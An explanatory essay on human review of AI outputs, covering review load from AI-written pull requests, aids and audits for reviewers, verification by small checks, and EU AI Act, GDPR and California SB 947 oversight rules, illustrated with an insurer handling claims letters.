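Programmers have faced this problem on a large scale. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague normally reviews before it becomes part of the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests per engineer.

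| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a reviewer's written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests that an AI tool reviewed | 19% | 84% |

The first row compares early 2025 with April 2026. In that time the company's pull requests rose 3.1-fold but the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5-fold, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment. The median pull request also grew, from 35 changed lines to 61.

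This did not cause an obvious fall in quality. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change did not rise, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written changes with bug fixes than with new features. But He and colleagues acknowledge that these measures miss defects, outages and code that is hard to maintain. A reviewer who approves a change without comment may still have read it carefully. The company did not limit spending on AI tools, and its developers chose when to adopt them, so other companies may see different results.

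Differences are less clear in public code projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers projects from 224 organisations and finds that people reviewed AI-written pull requests less often than others, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor, so it may reflect who submits the code more than how reviewers treat AI-written code. Reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell for all types of pull request.

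Adding an AI reviewer may not reduce people's workload. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) found that maintainers, who look after a project, handled about 14% more comments per pull request and 10% more pull requests after they adopted GitHub's Copilot reviewer. The AI's comments also need checking. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found that 89% of the developers surveyed checked whether AI comments on the pull requests they reviewed were valid.

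The insurer needs 667 hours a month to review 10,000 draft letters at four minutes each. If its clerks have only 400 hours, they can spend 2.4 minutes on each letter or leave 4,000 letters waiting. Under pressure they will probably read faster, but the approval records will still show that a person reviewed every letter.

It is better to start by drafting fewer replies. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) describes a New York health system that generated drafts for every patient message, although 80% of messages received no reply. Its staff used only 19.4% of the drafts, and the unneeded ones added to their reading. If 2,000 of the insurer's messages are thank-you cards, duplicates and other mail that needs no answer, not drafting replies to them would save 133 hours a month.

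The insurer should also set a daily limit on letters per clerk and let the queue grow when the mail exceeds that limit. A growing queue is visible to managers, unlike a fall in attention.

### Making review more effective

Marking doubtful fields can make better use of reviewers' time. Goh and Mueller designed their field scores partly for this purpose, with a short explanation of each doubt, but did not test the scores with people. Written criticism has more direct evidence. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc cite a 2022 study by Saunders and colleagues in which critiques written by a model helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed.

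Marks may lead reviewers to neglect anything unmarked. Suppose clerks catch 70% of errors without any marks. The insurer then introduces marks that cover 80% of the errors, and clerks catch 90% of the marked ones. Their overall rate rises to 86% if they still catch 70% of the unmarked errors, but only to 74% if they catch 10% of them.

A second aid is to show the source beside the claim. When the draft states that the plumber's invoice is for €1,240, the clerk's screen can show that line of the invoice. Unlike an explanation, the source is not written by the model, so the clerk can use it to check the model's claim. According to Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, Fok and Weld argued in 2024 that AI assistance improves people's decisions only when it makes the AI's recommendation easier to verify. This argument supports showing sources, but it does not measure how many more errors reviewers catch. The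 insurer could time its clerks and count the errors they miss with and without the source on the screen.

Neither aid helps much with omissions, because a missing sentence has no field to mark and no source to display. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tested machine judges on 293 clinical notes that each lacked one important fact, along with 112 complete notes. Judges that gave an overall verdict were little better than chance at distinguishing the incomplete notes from the complete ones. Two other methods first listed the facts in the record of the consultation, then looked for each fact in the note. The one that caught more omissions flagged 36.9% of the incomplete notes and 6.2% of the complete ones.

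That still leaves most omissions undetected, and the subjects were language models, not people. But a clerk can follow the same order. Before she reads a draft, code can list the deadline, the excess and the requested documents from the claim record, and she can tick off each one as she finds it. If she or the model made the list from the draft, it would be useless because it would lack any item the draft left out.

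The insurer could test whether any of these aids work by planting one error in each of 100 approved letters every month and mixing the letters with the clerks' ordinary work. Suppose the clerks catch 70 of the planted errors and also correct 525 serious errors in real drafts. If real errors are as easy to find as planted ones, the real drafts contained about 525 / 0.70 = 750 serious errors, and about 225 went out to customers. With only 100 planted errors, the true detection rate could plausibly be from 60% to 79%, so the clerks could have missed between about 140 and 350 serious errors.

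The planted errors should resemble past mistakes, including omissions, and the software must stop a letter with a planted error from being sent if a clerk approves it. Biro and colleagues' experiment shows that faulty drafts can reveal how much reviewers miss. It did not test whether planting errors regularly keeps reviewers alert, so the insurer should use the method mainly for measurement.

### Small checks instead of one verdict

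A reviewer who can't judge a long argument as a whole may still be able to check one step of it. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc work out when a series of small checks justifies accepting a claim. In their main example, a language model proposes a conference schedule and claims that it has no conflicts. The organiser reviews it as follows:

1. Before questioning the model, she lists every requirement, such as that a speaker's two sessions must not overlap.
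2. She draws one requirement at random and asks the model for the relevant records.
3. She compares the answer with the original records and rejects the schedule if the requirement fails.
4. She repeats the draw until she has enough evidence to accept the schedule or runs out of time.

Let q be the highest probability that a false claim passes a check which the reviewer performs correctly, and c the lowest probability that she does perform it correctly. A false claim then passes one check with a probability of at most

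1 − c × (1 − q)

and passes n checks with a probability of at most this value raised to the power n. If one of 100 requirements fails, a random draw misses it 99% of the time, so q is 0.99. With c at 0.9, the bound for one check is 0.991, and it takes 332 successful checks to bring the overall bound below 5%. For a list this short, checking every requirement once is clearly more practical than drawing them at random.

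More checks also give a correct claim more chances to fail. If the reviewer performs each check correctly 98% of the time and the model always supplies the right records, the method guarantees a correct claim only a 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%, chance of passing ten checks.

Small checks work better than one full check when they are much easier to do. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc compare two ways to check the product of two large tables of numbers, with the same total effort. Under their assumptions, a person who repeats the whole multiplication accepts a wrong result up to 6.2% of the time, compared with 3.3% for five small random checks. But if repeating the multiplication is half as demanding as they assumed, the 6.2% falls to 3.4%, and the small checks have almost no advantage.

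No people took part in this research, so nobody has measured the human error bounds on which the guarantee depends. The simulations used a second language model as the reviewer. With one pair of models, answers that the reviewer accepted without revision were 42 percentage points more accurate than the rest on one set of science questions. On a harder set, they were 7 points less accurate, although that difference may be due to chance. In an earlier experiment with people, which the researchers cite, each judge saw only one step of an argument. Their judgements varied widely, and the combined verdict was unreliable.

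The insurer can still use the format without relying on the guarantee. The screen could show a clerk separate questions about whether each of the burst-pipe letter's nine claims agrees with the file and whether each required item is present, instead of one question about whether the letter is acceptable. One clerk should answer all the questions, so that she also sees how the claims fit together. If she wrongly fails 1% of correct claims, about 9% of letters with nine correct claims will need a second look. The insurer can then randomly assign its planted errors to either this format or a single overall verdict, and compare how many the clerks catch and how long they take.

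## When a person must decide whatever the error rate

The cost rule for accepting a model's answers would let software refuse insurance claims if it made few enough mistakes. A person should still decide when the law requires it, when the action cannot be undone, or when the question has no agreed correct answer.

A yes-or-no output can meet all three conditions. The burst-pipe customer asks whether her policy covers the ruined floor. A "no" affects her rights under her contract. She may throw the floor away before anyone corrects a mistake, and two experienced claims handlers may disagree about whether the damage was gradual.

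### Sorting, oversight and publication under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act places its strictest duties on high-risk systems, which include certain safety-related products covered by the laws in Annex I and systems for the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring.

Article 6(3) of the AI Act exempts some Annex III systems (European Commission, AI Act Service Desk, *Article 6*). To qualify, a system must pose no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, and it must meet one of several conditions, such as performing only "a narrow procedural task". According to the Act's preamble, as copied on artificialintelligenceact.eu, such tasks include sorting incoming documents into categories and carry only limited risks, even in a high-risk setting. The exemption never covers a system that profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate them. It could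 therefore cover a recruiter's software for separating CVs from cover letters, but not software that ranks the candidates.

A provider (the company that develops a system or markets it under its own name) must document why the exemption applies and register the system in an EU database. The law firm Freshfields (2026) reports that the Commission proposed removing this registration requirement but that the proposal was dropped during negotiations.

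Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for automation bias, reject or reverse an output, and stop the system. They don't generally have to approve every output. But one of the Act's strictest review requirements applies to a bounded output, the match a system makes when it identifies someone remotely, for example by comparing faces on camera with a database. At least two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control.

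Under Article 50(4), organisations that publish AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that AI generated it, unless the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or organisation takes editorial responsibility for it. An insurer that publishes an AI-written guide to flood safety can therefore either label it as AI-generated or have an editor review it and take responsibility for it. The rule does not cover a private letter to one customer.

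*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties for high-risk systems. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a summary by the law firm COBALT, notes that the duties in Article 50 still apply from 2 August 2026. However, providers of generative AI systems on the market before that date have until 2 December 2026 to comply with Article 50(2), which requires them to mark the content their systems generate.

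| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Disclosure of published AI text, Article 50(4) | 2 August 2026 |
| Oversight of systems for Annex III uses, Article 14 | 2 December 2027 |
| Oversight of systems in Annex I products, Article 14 | 2 August 2028 |

High-risk systems already on the market by the later dates have to comply only if their design changes significantly after that. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

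### Meaningful involvement under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way (GDPR.eu, *Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*). The exceptions are when the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, when a law authorises it, or when the person has explicitly consented.

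Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must still let people obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making*, a copy of the official text, also shows a stricter rule for sensitive data, such as health data. An insurer can't base a solely automated decision on a customer's injuries unless she has explicitly consented or a law permits it for reasons of substantial public interest. In either case, the insurer must also protect her rights.

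Article 22 can therefore require human involvement either before the decision or only when someone asks for it. An insurer would find it hard to argue that automated refusals are necessary to perform its contracts if its claims handlers have managed without them for years.

Having a person sign off on an automated decision does not by itself exempt it from Article 22. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, guidance from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), quotes EU guidelines that require the review to be more than "a token gesture". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. AEPD adds that the reviewer must be free from pressure to agree and have enough time. Its example of too little time is someone who has to review 100 reports of 100 pages each in a day, or about 21 pages a minute.

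The Dutch authority expects reviewers to consider relevant factors beyond the algorithm's inputs, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025). In the ruined floor claim, a handler might phone the customer to ask where the damp smell came from, instead of only rereading the letter the model processed.

A company does not avoid the rule by buying a score from another company either. AEPD describes the *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023, in which the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if another organisation relies on the score "in a decisive way" when it decides. If a supplier scores claims for fraud and the insurer refuses every claim above a certain score, both companies should consider whether Article 22 applies to them.

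The Commission has proposed changes to the GDPR, but White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) notes that they were still under negotiation.

### California's rule on dismissal

On 30 September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 947, known as the No Robo Bosses Act, which takes effect on 1 July 2027. The law forbids employers to rely solely on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss an employee (GovBuddy, *SB 947*, 2026). Its definition of such a system covers software that produces "simplified output", such as a score, classification or recommendation, so the law applies largely to bounded outputs.

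An employer that relies primarily on such an output must do the following:

1. Have a person corroborate the decision, using the data behind the output or other evidence such as personnel files or interviews.
2. Disregard the output if the person cannot corroborate it or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading.
3. Tell the employee in writing that it relied primarily on the system, that a person corroborated the output, and whom to contact.
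4. Describe the employee's own data used by the system, if the employee asks.

Each violation carries a civil penalty of $500. National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026) points out that the law does not define "primarily relies", so courts may have to decide what the phrase means.

Suppose the insurer has an office in California, and its software recommends dismissing clerks who miss too many planted errors. A manager would have to corroborate each recommendation. TechRadar's *California Governor Gavin Newsom signs 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026) reports that the reviewer must bring separate evidence, but the law also lets the reviewer use the data behind the output. If the software has attributed one clerk's missed errors to another, a manager who checks only the log the software used may confirm the mistake, so reading the letters would be a better check.

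### Actions that cannot be undone

Suppose the burst-pipe customer asks whether her builder may tear out the floor before the inspector arrives. If the model wrongly answers "yes", the builder may destroy evidence of whether the leak was sudden or gradual, and if it wrongly answers "no", mould may spread while she waits.

The cost rule applies here, but as with the injury question, the insurer may never have enough evidence to use it. If a wrong "yes" costs $20,000 and a review by an expert who is always right costs $20, the error rate must be at most 0.1%, and establishing that takes about 3,000 labelled cases. If 50 customers a month ask about tearing out a floor, collecting those cases takes five years, and the insurer will probably have changed models by then.

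Cost is also a poor measure when someone other than the insurer suffers the harm, or when money cannot repair it. For example, a low average error rate does not help a customer whose evidence is gone.

Review is useful here only if it comes before the action. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees the EU institutions' use of personal data. Its paper *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes the time before an output takes effect as the critical window for preventing harm. The AEPD, Spain's data protection authority, gives the example of transport, where a decision may take effect too quickly for anyone to intervene. If software refuses to let a passenger board a flight, she misses it even if she wins an appeal the next day.

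People make mistakes too, so it is even better to make the action reversible where possible. The insurer could tell the customer to photograph the floor, keep several damaged boards and start drying the room. Blocking action by default would not be safe here, because the damage gets worse during the wait. A payment is easier to hold, since a one-day delay gives a clerk time to stop it.

### Questions without an agreed answer

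Some questions have a right answer even if nobody knows it at the time, such as whether the pipe burst on 27 or 28 February. Others have no agreed answer even when everyone has the same facts. For example, the policy excludes gradual water damage, but it may not state how long damage must continue before it counts as gradual.

Suppose two handlers separately decide 100 old claims of this kind and agree on 70. The outcome of the other 30 depends on which handler decides them. A model that copies the first handler perfectly would score 100% against her decisions and 70% against her colleague's. Both figures measure how often the model agrees with a particular person, not how often it is right.

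When a person decides, someone with authority has weighed the case and can explain and change the decision, though the answer may still be wrong. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) recommends that more than one person independently oversee high-impact decisions, such as disciplinary proceedings or the withdrawal of funds. It also calls for a documented way to resolve disagreements. Without these measures, the insurer may replace the model's tendencies with those of whichever handler is on duty.

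Managers can also settle part of the question in advance. They could, for example, decide that damage is gradual if the first signs appeared more than 14 days before the customer reported it. Software can then help find the date of the first signs, which is a question of fact. The customer's cupboard has smelled of damp since Christmas, so the rule would class her damage as gradual if the smell came from the same leak. A handler should still be able to depart from the rule, because managers can't foresee every case.

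### The dispute over mandatory review

Supporters of mandatory review argue that someone must answer for decisions about people. Levitina (2024) calls human oversight a fundamental safeguard against inappropriate judgements by machines in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP) told the Dutch authority that intervention must be "active, informed, empowered, and accountable". In California, the union leader Lorena Gonzalez welcomed SB 947 and three related laws as a way to ensure human oversight and "put workers first", according to TechRadar.

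The right to contest a decision is another reason for human review. An appeal can bring out facts missing from the file, for example that the damp smell came from a different cupboard. Under the EDPS checklist, appeal routes should be accessible and easy to use. If an appeal went only to the same software, the customer would have little chance to explain why the software's answer was wrong.

Critics warn that review can become a formality and hide who is responsible. In its 2025 paper, the EDPS says that adding a person does not by itself ensure better outcomes and should not be used to deflect accountability. It cites Wagner (2019), who used the term "quasi-automation" for human decisions influenced by a system's recommendations. It also cites Crootof and colleagues (2023), who warn that combining people and machines can produce "the worst of both worlds" by adding human slowness and bias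 to a machine's inflexibility.

The EDPS gives two British examples. In Durham, police officers had the final say over a tool that predicted reoffending, but they often followed its recommendation. In 2020, England's exam regulator used an algorithm that gave about 40% of students lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The regulator's external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied.

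Others object to the burden on business. When Newsom vetoed a broader version of the California law in 2025, he complained that it imposed notification requirements even on users of "the most innocuous tools" (Elletson, *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*, 2025). That bill would have covered hiring, promotion and most other employment decisions (National Law Review, *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*, 2026). The California Chamber of Commerce also led the opposition to SB 947 (California Assembly, *SB 947*).

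The evidence that reviewers often miss errors supports the critics' view that a reviewer's signature does not make a decision safe. But the British examples involve people who deferred to a system or had no power over it, so they support strengthening review more than removing it. Levitina, who supports oversight, also finds that the GDPR and the AI Act do too little to ensure its quality. A reviewer without time or authority does more harm than good if her employer can blame her for the system's mistakes.

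The insurer can test whether its review is a formality. Suppose the model recommends 400 refusals a month, and a separate check of a random sample suggests that 10%, or about 40, are wrong. If handlers caught 70% of these errors, they would reverse about 28 refusals. If they reverse only two, they are probably approving refusals without examining them. The insurer needs the separate check because handlers would also reverse few refusals if the model were nearly always right.

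### The insurer's three outputs

| Output | Does the law require a person? | Can the insurer undo a mistake? | Is there an agreed answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of department | Probably not | Usually, by forwarding the message | Usually, under the written definitions |
| Refusal of a claim | Usually, before the decision or on request | Only partly | Not always |
| Drafted reply | Only if it conveys such a decision | Sometimes | On facts, usually; on advice, often not |

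The insurer can base its routing policy on error rates and costs. The insurance entry in Annex III covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance, not the sorting of mail, so the router is unlikely to be high-risk. A misdirected letter normally causes only a short delay. This would change if the insurer added a "no action needed" option that closed messages automatically, because closing a valid claim has much the same effect on the customer as refusing it.

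A claims handler should decide every refusal, even if the model is more accurate than the handlers on old claims. She needs to read the customer's letter and the policy before she sees the model's recommendation, and she must be free to reject it. If each review takes 15 minutes, reviewing 400 refusals a month takes 100 hours. The refusal letter should name someone the customer can contact and explain how to appeal. Insurance law may add duties, and the insurer has to check them in each country where it operates.

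Whether a person must review a drafted reply depends more on its content than its format. A letter that only confirms receipt of an invoice meets none of the three conditions, so the insurer can use the error rate to decide whether a clerk must read it. A draft that tells the customer her floor is not covered needs a handler's decision, like any other refusal, even if the insurer's software has labelled it a routine reply.
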